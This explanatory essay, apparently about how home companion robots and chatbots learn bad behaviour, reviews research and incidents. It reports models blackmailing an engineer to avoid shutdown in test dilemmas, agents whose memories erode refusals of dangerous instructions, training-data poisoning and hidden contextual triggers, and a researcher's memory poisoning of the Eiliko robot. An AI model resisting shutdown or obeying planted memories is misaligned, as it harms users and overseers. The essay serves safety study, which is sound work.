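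*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and showed that it has little to do with programming. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o answer each question correctly, obviously wrongly and subtly wrongly. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any field caused broad misbehaviour, more than insecure code did, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. The paper's explanation is that the model contains features for different personas, or characters, and that the training strengthens the wrong ones.

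This matters for a company that trains its robots on recordings from customers' homes, because subtly wrong advice is the kind most likely to go unnoticed among thousands of conversations about health and money. However, the models in these experiments were trained only on bad examples, while most of a household's conversations would be harmless.

Diluting the bad examples may not fully solve the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4o after training on mixtures with different proportions of insecure code. The model misbehaved more often when an unrelated question was accompanied by text from a programming task than when the question came alone. Code templates had the largest effect, and a note about a Python programmer had a more moderate one. In the words of the paper's subtitle, common interventions can hide the problem "behind contextual triggers". Rehearsal also works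 by mixing in good examples, so a manufacturer could rehearse a robot's good manners, test it in a tidy laboratory and find nothing wrong, even though the bad behaviour would return in a room that resembled the original recordings.

### Lessons that stay where someone taught them

Anthropic, which makes Claude, had the opposite problem, because the good behaviour it wanted to spread often didn't. In fictional dilemmas, Claude and other companies' models had sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it still misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

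The researchers first fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but the rate of misbehaviour only fell from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the AI to reason about its values, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI in these examples still resisted but also explained why, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

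Even that success was partly limited to situations like those in training. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate, wider set of automated checks. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas before releasing it. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training.

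The most efficient training set was quite different from the test: a user has an ethical problem and Claude only gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in the wider checks. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

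Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude had misbehaved largely because its earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversation and did not carry over to situations where it could act by using software tools. A companion robot spends much of its time acting, so a manufacturer that teaches it good manners through conversation alone may find that they don't carry over to its physical actions.

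In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story was called something other than Claude. The lesson had become tied to a particular character. Families like to name their robots, so it would be worth checking whether a robot behaves as well under a name the family chose as it did under the one its maker used in training.

Such narrowness seems to be common. Lindsey (2026), an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly. Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

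### How both can be true

Training on 6,000 pieces of bad code can spoil a model's character, while training on 10,000 examples of good conduct barely improves it. The fist bumps in the hallway suggest that this happens because training tends to change whatever most easily accounts for the examples. A change of character accounts well for an assistant giving harmful answers to people who trusted it. But if an AI turns down much the same temptation 10,000 times, a rule about that temptation is enough to account for the examples, and the model can learn the rule without becoming more honest elsewhere. When the examples include reasons, the narrow rule fits them less well, because the same reasons apply to other cases.

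This interpretation can't be the full explanation. A model trained on insecure code could also learn a rule that applies only to programming, and the effect of the programming templates suggests that this partly happens. The same training can therefore produce both a broad change and a narrow one, with the worst behaviour appearing in contexts that resemble the training.

The two lines of research also judge success differently. Bad behaviour only has to spread a little to count as broad, because a polite model that starts to give a vicious answer to one question in ten has plainly changed for the worse across many subjects. But a model that behaves well in nine dilemmas out of ten is still a serious problem for its makers, so good behaviour has to spread almost everywhere.

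It helps if a family tells the robot the reason for a gesture as well as showing it the movement. "We bump fists to celebrate" gives the robot a basis for judging that a fist bump doesn't suit a funeral, which a recording of the movement does not. But Kutasov and colleagues used thousands of carefully rewritten examples, so one sentence shouldn't be expected to have the same effect on a model's weights. It would be more useful in the robot's stored memory, where the model can read it each time.

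### Drift in a long conversation

A model's character can also shift within a single conversation, while its weights stay the same. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in a model's internal activity that runs from its usual character, the helpful assistant, towards other characters. The researchers then had GPT-5 play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each kind of subject, and measured how far the other model moved along this direction.

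Qwen 3 32B drifted only slightly in conversations about programming or writing. It drifted much further when the user talked through emotional troubles, as in therapy, or asked philosophical questions about what AI is aware of. The simulated users weren't trying to trick the model out of its role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews earlier work in which an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself.

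This is somewhat reassuring for programmers but not for buyers of companion robots, because someone who lives alone with a robot is much more likely to tell it about a bereavement than to ask it for a spreadsheet formula. However, the measurement is of internal activity, and a model that has moved away from its usual character may have become more solemn without treating anyone badly.

Starting a new conversation should undo the drift, since the weights haven't changed. But if a companion robot's software saves a summary of each evening's conversation and gives it to the model the next day, some of the altered manner could return, and a temporary change would become a form of learning in deployment.

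### What harmless memories can do

The robot's memory can affect its behaviour even when every record in it is harmless. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied this in an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks by using software or giving commands. Their agent solved programming problems and saved notes on the strategies it used. Before it had any notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and successfully produced the code for 0.6%. After three rounds of ordinary programming problems, it refused 54.4% and succeeded for 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases.

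Before considering each request, the model now read notes on how to complete programming jobs, but its weights never changed.

Shao and colleagues also found that agents can draw the wrong conclusion from past success. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them. In one, a service agent whose refunds had pleased customers offered a refund to someone who hadn't asked for one. In another, reassurance and breathing exercises had worked well for earlier patients, so the agent recommended them to a patient who had been shot. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made such mistakes in more than 60% of cases.

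The researchers wrote the histories by hand to expose the problem, so the figure doesn't measure how often it would occur in normal use. But a companion robot could easily build up such a history by itself. If its owner has thanked it for soothing words on forty bad evenings, its records will steer it towards soothing words on the evening when the owner has chest pains. This resembles how chatbots learn flattery from users' ratings, except that the robot's lesson is stored in its memory.

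The test closest to a home setting is in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The agents worked in a simulated household and saved what they learned from harmless chores. The researchers then gave them a separate set of dangerous instructions. For each instruction, the software retrieved the three most relevant memories, and the researchers counted how often the agents carried the instructions out.

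A longer input can also make a model less careful, whatever the text is about. To check this, Zhao's team repeated the test without the memories and instead added text of the same length to the general instructions. The table shows the percentage of dangerous instructions each agent carried out.

| Model | No memories | Extra text of the same length | Memories of harmless chores |
|---|---|---|---|
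| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

The extra text made little difference, so the content of the memories must be responsible. The increases are moderate, and quite small for Qwen3-235B, but they all go the same way. The agents became less safe early on and didn't recover as they did more chores. In runs of more than 800 steps, their safety kept declining.

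Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the memory described an action that is safe in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something. In others, it was just a routine for opening things and putting objects inside. Both kinds of memory include how to complete a task but not when to avoid it.

The third group of cases is less alarming than it looks. In the household, it made up 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. In these cases, the memory mainly helped the agent write its commands in the correct format. Without the memory, the agent had failed at the dangerous task because it got the commands wrong, and the test counted that failure as safe.

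The agents became even less safe when they retrieved more memories at once. ARMAR-6's software would be a good candidate for the same test on a real machine, because it always retrieved 16 episodes in its main experiments, and those episodes were mostly about what to do.

An obvious remedy is for the robot to remember its refusals as well. When Zhao's team gave agents a mixture of harmless and harmful tasks, memories of refusing made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests. A robot that remembers refusing to set fire to curtains might then refuse to light birthday candles.

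## What has happened when machines learned from the public without review?

The agents in those experiments learned only from tasks that researchers chose. Several companies have let machines learn from the public with nobody choosing the lessons, and had to find out afterwards what the machines had learned and how to remove it. Most of these machines were chatbots or other software. The exception is Eiliko, a palm-sized talking robot.

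### Watson and the dictionary of slang

IBM's Watson, best known for competing on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, picked up swearing from the Urban Dictionary. Its developers had wanted it to handle informal expressions such as "OMG" and "hot mess". According to Techdirt's *IBM Researcher Feeds Watson Supercomputer The 'Urban Dictionary'; Very Quickly Regrets It*, Watson couldn't distinguish polite language from profanity, and in a test it used "bullshit" in an answer to a researcher.

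Nobody had tried to corrupt Watson. The people who wrote the definitions wrote them for readers who mostly knew already where such words belong, so Watson learned what the words meant but not when to use them.

The team of 35 people then deleted the Urban Dictionary from Watson's memory and built a filter to stop Watson from swearing. Techdirt adds that Watson had also picked up some bad habits from Wikipedia, so the team may well have needed the filter to catch bad language that didn't come from the Urban Dictionary.

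The developers could delete the whole dictionary because it was apparently a separate body of text. But along with the swearing, Watson lost the harmless slang it was supposed to learn, such as "hot mess". At least the developers noticed the problem in their own tests, before any customer did.

### Replies taught by strangers

Users can directly teach SimSimi, a chatbot that the company ISMaker created in 2002. In a system of this kind, a user enters a sentence and a suitable reply, and the software stores the two together. Another user who types something similar may then get that reply word for word, even if it is an insult.

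Thailand banned the app in 2012, after users had taught it to swear and to criticise leading politicians. Most parents would want the swearing removed, but plenty of people would consider the criticism of politicians a good lesson. Who reviews the lessons therefore matters as much as whether anybody does.

In March 2017, anti-bullying campaigners called for a ban on SimSimi, a chatbot that learns replies from its users. If users can teach a chatbot any reply, they can teach it what to answer when somebody types a classmate's name. A list of forbidden words wouldn't catch "Nobody at school likes her", because each of those words is harmless on its own.

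SimSimi, an app popular with children in Brazil, was suspended there in April 2018 after accusations that it had sent users sexual language, bullying messages and death threats. Its developer called the suspension "inevitable" and accepted that the app had a significant negative effect on society, at least in the preceding days.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a collection is hard to keep clean. Suppose 1 in 100 stored replies is abusive, and a child receives 100 replies, each picked independently:

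*chance of at least one abusive reply = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63*

If moderators remove nine-tenths of the abuse, leaving 1 abusive reply in 1,000, a child's chance of seeing at least one falls to about 10%. Among 100,000 such children, about 9,500 would still see abuse, and users would keep adding new replies.

### What did Tay learn?

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay imitated the language of a 19-year-old American, and Microsoft designed it to learn from the people it talked to. Some users promptly fed it racist and sexist material, and it began to post similar tweets. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

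That is an average of 100 tweets a minute. If a reviewer took ten seconds to read and approve each tweet, Microsoft would have needed 17 reviewers working without a break.

Many of Tay's offensive tweets didn't require any learning, although people often describe Tay as a machine that learned racism in a day. If a user told it to "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever came next, which a program can do without storing anything. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft built this function in or Tay somehow acquired it.

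Other tweets are harder to explain. When somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered: "It was made up". There are at least three ways this could have come about:

1. The text Microsoft used to build Tay already contained Holocaust denial.
2. Tay's software saved users' tweets and retrieved one that seemed to fit the question.
3. Microsoft's software trained the model during the day, and users' tweets changed its weights.

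Only the second and third would count as learning in deployment, and the public does not know which of the three happened. Microsoft could have found out by putting the same question to a copy of Tay that had never been online. If that copy had also denied the Holocaust, the users that day could not have been the cause.

Microsoft blamed Tay's behaviour on "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy found the behaviour understandable, because Tay was copying people who were deliberately offensive and Microsoft had not taught it what was inappropriate. Both explanations can be true. Yampolskiy also compared the case to Watson's, although the people who taught Watson had meant no harm.

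Microsoft had foreseen some trouble, so Tay gave safe, prepared answers on certain sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. Prepared answers only help with subjects that someone has anticipated.

Microsoft had already run a similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, which had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014 without a major incident. That record would have made Tay look like a reasonable risk. But people chatting with a machine for company don't test it the way a crowd does when competing to make it say something awful.

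Microsoft began to delete the worst tweets while Tay was still running, but this did not necessarily remove whatever had made Tay post them. Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post suspected that staff had also begun to edit Tay's replies, because Tay gave several users almost the same answer in favour of gender equality. If so, even Tay's acceptable replies are poor evidence of what it had learned.

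A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. It tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should take a rest. More than 200,000 followers could see this, and Microsoft quickly took Tay down again. The drug tweets don't show whether Tay had kept anything it learned on the first day, since they too could have come from the text it started with. In December 2016, Microsoft released a successor, Zo.

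### Grok and the posts it read

Nine years later, Grok, a more advanced chatbot, did something that looked very similar. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is unrelated to the soft toy of the same name, and replies publicly to users of X, formerly Twitter. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a change to software "upstream" of the bot, according to its apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes at length. The company said that outdated code in that software made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, for 16 hours. It described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* recounts that Musk had promoted an update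 a few days earlier that would "significantly" improve Grok's answers, so outsiders had some reason to suspect newly trained weights.

When a user addresses a chatbot in a public discussion, software typically gives the model its maker's instructions along with the posts it is to answer. xAI said the fault lay somewhere in this step. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the company also blamed some of the instructions, one of which began "You tell it like it is". The extremist posts affected Grok the same way an explanation of "the bridge" affects a robot during a single conversation.

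If that is right, Grok had not learned anything in the sense used here. The remedy fits this explanation, because xAI removed the old code and restructured the surrounding system, and did not mention retraining in its apology. According to Storyboard18, xAI also froze Grok's public account on the Tuesday evening but let people keep chatting with it privately, which would have been odd if the company had thought the model itself was at fault.

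It is less clear whether xAI changed any weights afterwards. The company said in its first response, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), that it had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posted it, and that X's users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model". That could mean new weights, but companies also use "the model" loosely for the whole product. PolitiFact reports that Grok attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration". This is even weaker evidence, because a chatbot usually cannot inspect its own history and may produce an explanation that only sounds right.

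Musk gave another explanation, that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and "too eager to please". This doesn't quite fit xAI's statement, because a less compliant model could have processed the same posts without imitating them. The outdated code may explain when Grok began to misbehave, while its training explains why it was so easily influenced. xAI is the only source for what went wrong inside its system, and it has a commercial interest in blaming old code that ran for sixteen hours rather than the model it sells.

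### Swearing at the housing company

In February 2026, Russian media reported that a voice robot had learned to swear from its callers. The robot was software that answered the phone for companies that manage blocks of flats, whose residents call about things like broken heating.

The story has one source, Mikhail Viktorov, the president of a Russian industry association for information modelling, who told it to the news agency TASS at a construction forum in Siberia. Vedomosti's *Нейросеть пришлось отучать от мата после общения с клиентами компании ЖКХ* (2026) and Mail.ru both credit TASS, so they count as one piece of evidence. Viktorov introduced the story as a funny one. The developers had noticed the swearing within the first month, and he explained it with a Russian proverb meaning that people pick up the habits of the company they keep.

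The story is believable, but most of the details are missing. Viktorov didn't name the developer, and he wasn't speaking as one of the robot's builders. He didn't say whether the robot ever swore at a caller or whether the developers caught the swearing in their own checks. In Mail.ru's quotation, he said that the problem had to be eliminated, but not how. Both outlets report that the developers had to retrain the network, which may be accurate or may just be a journalist's wording.

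This could happen if developers train a language model on transcripts of its own calls. If every line counts equally in training, the model learns to produce the callers' lines as well as its own. Developers can avoid this by including the callers' words as context but adjusting the model's weights only on the replies. The robot shouldn't swear at residents, but it does need to understand swearing, since someone with water coming through the ceiling may well swear when reporting it.

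Viktorov was at the forum to recommend such robots. He said they take 80 to 90% of all calls, so two or three people can do the work of twenty, and that their answers satisfy 80% of callers. But when a robot learns from those calls, a smaller staff also means that fewer people can hear what it has started to say.

These callers weren't trolls and probably didn't know they were teaching anything. The voice robot is therefore a better guide than Tay to what might happen in a family home, where a robot will hear people swear when they stub a toe.

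### A robot that believed the Earth was flat

Eilik and Eiliko are small robots with animated faces, made by the Chinese company Energize Lab. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* describes both as companions that hold spoken conversations. But Gulf News' *Why desktop robots are learning to show personality* notes that the standard Eilik, whose frowns and little dances are programmed reactions to touch, has no AI or voice interaction, according to the maker's information. What follows is therefore more likely to apply to Eiliko than to the standard Eilik.

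Cybernews explains how the system handled conversations:

1. The robot sends what it hears to the company's servers in Beijing, where software turns it into text.
2. Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes a reply.
3. The servers turn the reply into speech and send it back to the robot.
4. Every night, the system analyses the conversations and updates a profile of the household, with 24 categories of information such as names, ages and family relationships.

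The reply in the second step also depends on the robot's stored memory and on written instructions that describe its personality, so somebody else who changes these can change what the robot says. In October 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a security researcher, altered a robot's memory so that it said the Earth was flat. When challenged, it said it had checked this itself and told its listener not to fall off into space. Azdoufal also planted an invented prejudice against people with green hair, and the robot repeated it.

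Azdoufal then repeated the demonstration on an Eiliko belonging to a reporter from The Verge, a technology news site. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that the robot began to call the reporter Martha and claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. When the reporter cited a teacher on the shape of the Earth, it replied that the teacher was wrong. Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* adds that the robot advised against spending time with people with green hair.

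The fact that the Earth is round must have appeared in Qwen's training text an enormous number of times, yet one false memory apparently overrode it. A companion robot's model has to rely on its stored records for details that its training could not have included, such as what a particular family calls its living room. If the software presents a claim about the Earth's shape in the same way as those details, the model may well accept it too. Qwen's claim that it had checked for itself could have been part of the planted record, or the model could have made it up to play its role convincingly.

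The reporter's robot is less clear evidence about memory than Azdoufal's own experiment, because Azdoufal had changed both the robot's memory and how its language model responded. Cybernews reports that Azdoufal could also switch a robot to a different model or voice, and that the owner would have no indication of the change. An owner whose robot suddenly dislikes green hair can't tell from its behaviour whether its memory, instructions or model has changed.

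The robot still warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car. When asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the subject, which was hardly a safe answer. TechSpot doesn't mention any planted memory about either subject, so the warning about strangers may have survived only because nobody had tried to overwrite it. In a later test, the same robot gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

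No member of the public taught Eiliko any of this, but the case is relevant because a robot would keep what its family teaches it in the kind of memory that Azdoufal edited. The system was also filling in its household profiles every night without asking anybody. One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker as kind and hardworking, but also isolated and slow to trust family members. The robot's owner presumably never meant to teach it that. If nobody could read and correct such a record, it could shape how a robot spoke to its owner for months, even if it was wrong or true only of one bad week.

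Sources disagree on the number of stored conversations. TechSpot, citing The Verge's investigation, reports 13 million from about 68,000 active robots, while Cybernews, citing Azdoufal's own report, gives about 8.3 million. Neither outlet explains the difference. Averaged over 68,000 robots, the totals come to about 190 or 120 conversations each, and either would be enough for a fairly detailed profile. More than 31,000 of the profiles belonged to children, who may be more willing than a reporter to believe a robot over a teacher.

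Energize Lab gave no substantive answer at first. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta*, it has since apologised, disabled remote changes to the robots' replies and suspended all long-term memory. As with Watson's dictionary, this took away useful material along with the harmful. An owner whose Eiliko had correctly remembered a birthday or a pet's name would lose the use of that memory too.

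### Crowds, callers and one researcher

The six cases differ in who supplied the material and in how many people could come across the result.

| Machine | Who supplied the material | Where it was kept | Who could come across it | What the company or government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | Authors of a public website, without malice | A body of text | IBM's own testers | Deleted the text and added a filter |
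| SimSimi | Users, some of them hostile | Stored replies | Other users | Ban in Thailand, suspension in Brazil |
| Tay | Twitter users, many of them hostile | Not publicly known | Anybody on Twitter | Shut it down |
| Grok | Users of X, some of them extremists | Only in the model's input, according to xAI | Anybody on X | Removed old code and blocked hate speech |
| Russian voice robot | Callers, probably without malice | Not publicly known | Possibly any caller | Corrected it, by unknown means |
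| Eiliko | A researcher, as a test | Stored memory, along with changes to the model's responses | People near the test robots, potentially every owner | Disabled remote changes and suspended the memory |

Malicious teaching made the results worse and produced them much faster, but Watson and the voice robot picked up bad language without it. A manufacturer that guarded only against trolls would have missed both cases. In a home, a robot is more likely to learn bad behaviour from a tired parent, or from a child like the ones who insulted their talking toys, than from an organised crowd.

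A private robot isn't exposed to a crowd like Tay's, but the public also can't see what it has learned. Tay and Grok embarrassed their makers publicly, and both makers acted within a day or so. The voice robot's developers took up to a month to notice the swearing, even though they were presumably looking at its calls. A robot that picks up a family's contempt for the neighbours might repeat it for years, since the only people who hear it are the ones it learned from. The known cases are only those that somebody noticed and reported, so they can't show how often such things happen. A chatbot can also talk to a great many people without making the news, as Xiaoice did in 40 million uneventful conversations.

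If the maker keeps each household's records apart, what a family teaches its robot, including any mistakes, affects only that household. But Eiliko's memories were on the company's servers, and Azdoufal said that an attacker could make similar changes to every robot at once. Keeping the records apart doesn't prevent this if the attacker can edit all of them.

Eiliko is the only physical robot of the six, unless the Eilik can talk after all, and the problem was what it said. No owner in these cases taught a home robot a harmful movement. The closest example is the lesson about speed that a user taught ARMAR-6 in a laboratory, without meaning any harm. That lesson was in stored memory, as was Eiliko's flat-Earth claim.

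## How can a lesson be checked before the robot acts on it?

ARMAR-6's software applied each lesson immediately, and users never saw the examples that the editor wrote from their corrections. A manufacturer can guard against bad lessons by choosing who teaches the robot, filtering what they teach, testing an update before sending it out, and limiting what the motors can do whatever the robot has learned.

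Suppose the daughter who taught the family's robot to bump fists finds its version too gentle. She pulls its arm back, drives its fist hard into her palm and cheers. After she repeats this five times, the robot has six consistent demonstrations from a delighted teacher. But a bump that hard could hurt her grandfather, who has arthritis in his hands and is coming to lunch.

### A teacher with a veto

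The most cautious choice of teacher is a competent adult who can stop each action before the robot performs it. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, using a method they called SPARC (supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies).

Children aged 8 to 10 at two primary schools in Plymouth, England, played a game about food chains on a large touchscreen. They had to keep ten animals alive by moving them to suitable food. NAO, a small humanoid robot on the other side of the screen, could encourage them, remind them of the rules, point something out or move an animal towards its food. A psychology PhD student with limited knowledge of machine learning taught it through a tablet:

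1. The student picks an action for the robot and marks what makes it suitable, such as a hungry mouse and some wheat.
2. The robot performs the action, and the software stores it together with those details of the game.
3. When the game reaches a similar state, the software suggests the same action on the tablet.
4. The student accepts the suggestion, cancels it or picks something else. If she does nothing, the robot performs it after a short delay.

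The study included 75 children. With 25 of them, the robot only gave instructions at the start. With another 25, it learned from the student during the game. It then played with 25 more by itself, using what it had learned.

After just over three hours of teaching, the robot could give the same kinds of help as the student at much the same moments, though it used some kinds more or less often than she had. Children who received help, whether or not the student supervised the robot, found more correct pairs of animal and food than those who received none. But tests before and after the game did not show that they learned more. Children gained 12% of the knowledge they had been missing when the robot gave no help, 11% when the student supervised it, and 14% when it worked alone. These differences are small enough to be chance.

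The researchers didn't compare the learned behaviour with a simple script or random prompts, either of which might have worked as well. The study is therefore good evidence that a robot can copy its teacher, but weaker evidence that copying works better than these simpler methods.

Supervising the robot took the student quite a lot of work. She accepted, cancelled and picked about as many actions with the last child as with the first, although the researchers had expected her to do less as the robot learned. According to her diary, the robot made so many suggestions in one early session that she cancelled them all to avoid letting a bad one through. Near the end she found the robot easy to control, but still tended to reject its suggestions "even when they are valid".

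SPARC treats silence as permission, so a busy family would probably approve some actions by mistake. For example, a parent who turns away to take something out of the oven approves whatever the robot does next.

### The coach who never kept quiet

*In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot* (Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2020) describes the same approach, used over 11 weeks in a university gym. Pepper coached ten people on a treadmill through Couch to 5km, a British health service programme of 27 sessions that gradually replaces walking with running. One person dropped out. The teacher was a fitness instructor who had already spent 12.5 hours helping the researchers design the robot's role and actions.

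The instructor could have Pepper praise a runner, tell a joke, mention the time left or say to speed up. To choose its own suggestion, the software finds the closest stored example of each action and calculates:

*expected reward = similarity to the stored example × reward for that example*

The reward was 1 if the instructor had chosen or accepted the action, −1 if he had refused it, and 0 if he had simply let it happen. The zero is sensible because the robot can act once when the instructor stays silent, without learning to do the same again. Suppose somebody is struggling through the last minute of a run (the numbers are invented). The closest example of praise has a similarity of 0.90 and a reward of 1, so praise scores 0.90. The closest joke has a similarity of 0.95, but the instructor refused it, so a joke scores −0.95. The robot therefore suggests praise.

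Pepper eventually ran 28 sessions by itself, using a mix of actions close to the instructor's. The instructor had said that two of the runners needed different kinds of support, and Pepper treated them differently. A second version of the coach, which followed fixed rules written with the same instructor, treated them almost identically. Participants' comments also favoured the version that had learned, though the researchers call this analysis preliminary.

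The robot learned what to do and for whom, but not when to keep quiet. Its software received new data twice a second and made a suggestion every time. Winkle's team had already limited it to one suggestion every ten seconds to spare the instructor, and lengthened the interval to thirty seconds before letting the robot work alone. The examples may explain the problem, since they recorded what the instructor did but included no clear cases of him deciding to do nothing.

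The instructor had left jokes and "speed up" out of the fixed rules because a badly timed joke could put people off and a badly timed order to run faster could be dangerous. The version of the robot that learned could still use both, even though it was the one with poor timing.

In *LEADOR*, Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021) draw on both studies to argue that experts should teach robots on site, among the people the robots will serve. Much of what a therapist or trainer knows is intuitive, so it is hard to write down as rules in advance. In a home, though, the grandfather is the expert on how hard a robot may touch his hands, and he wasn't there when the daughter gave her lesson.

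### Whose lesson counts?

Both of those robots had a single teacher. A family robot has parents, children and visitors, who will sometimes teach it opposite things.

A person's authority to teach the robot depends on the subject, so the simplest solution, a ranking with parents at the top, falls short. The daughter knows best how she likes to be greeted, but she is a poor judge of how hard the robot may hit anybody else. A robot could therefore store the teacher's name with each greeting and use it only with that person until somebody else asks for it. The hard fist bump would then stay between the robot and the daughter, as long as the robot doesn't mistake someone else for her.

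In 2026, Dey, Riener and Dosen proposed in *Science Robotics* that robots should learn how far to trust each person. This "trust-aware memory" is one of six features they recommend for robots that work with people. Sharmita Dey, a robotics researcher at ETH Zurich, explained in Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026) that the robot would remember its successes and failures with a person, as well as that person's preferences, and its trust would develop from this history.

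This is a proposal without test results, and a simple version shows how it might go wrong. Suppose the robot uses this rule:

*trust = (good lessons + 1) ÷ (all lessons + 2)*

A stranger starts with a score of 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50. The daughter has taught the robot 50 things, of which 40 turned out well, so her score is 41 ÷ 52 = 0.79. Her grandfather has taught it one thing, which turned out well, so his score is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. If they disagree about how hard to bump his fist, the robot will follow her lesson. The rule favors people who teach a lot, and children are likely to teach the most.

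The robot would also need to know which lessons turned out well. If it relies on people's reactions, the daughter's cheering counts as evidence that her own lesson was good. Someone with bad intentions could first earn its trust by teaching it twenty harmless things. Hortensius and Kret, who study honesty between people and robots, point out that people often cheat even in simple interactions.

Nautilus quotes Dey as wanting people to supervise what a robot learns, first in controlled experiences and only afterwards in the real world. Dey said that keeping people involved "won't completely mitigate" bias, "but it would help".

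### Telling helpers from trolls

A company that collects lessons from many people can compare the lessons and throw out those that look wrong. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), at Meta, tested several ways to do this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They worked with text, and their models are now old, but a company training robots on customers' feedback would also have to deal with unreliable lessons.

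In one test, simulated users submitted messages and labelled each one safe or unsafe, and a small language model learned from the labels. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and the rest were trolls. An ordinary troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A "gaslight troll" submitted only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe.

To find the trolls, the software trains a model on some of the messages and uses it to predict the labels of the others. If a prediction differs from the user's label, the software flags the message as suspicious. It can remove suspicious messages individually, remove all messages from users with too many suspicious ones, or do both. The table shows how often the final model was wrong.

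| What the software removed | Only helpers | Helpers and ordinary trolls | Helpers and gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the trolls' bad examples | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combination worked best against ordinary trolls. Removing users entirely was too crude by itself, because even a troll who lies 80% of the time gives some correct labels. But all three kinds of removal made things worse against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind to compare with the trolls' messages.

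Filtering also removed good lessons. Against ordinary trolls, only 54% of the examples the combined method removed were from trolls. In the test with no trolls, the three removal methods discarded some of the helpers' work and made the model slightly worse.

A gentler method keeps or removes each message by a score that also takes its author into account:

*score = a × score of this message + (1 − a) × average score of the user's other messages*

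With *a* at 0.5, a doubtful message that scores 0.5 rises to 0.70 if the user's other messages average 0.9, and falls to 0.35 if they average 0.2. On 527 real messages to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, this method found bad messages more reliably than judging each message alone. The drawback for the family's robot is that the daughter is usually a good teacher, so her record would make the hard fist bump more likely to pass the check.

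Meta later used such filtering on a much larger scale. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the chatbot learned from its users in large batches rather than during conversations. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) report that about 30% of conversations were hostile or contained a lot of toxic messages. Users had also given more than 94,000 of the chatbot's replies a thumbs up or down.

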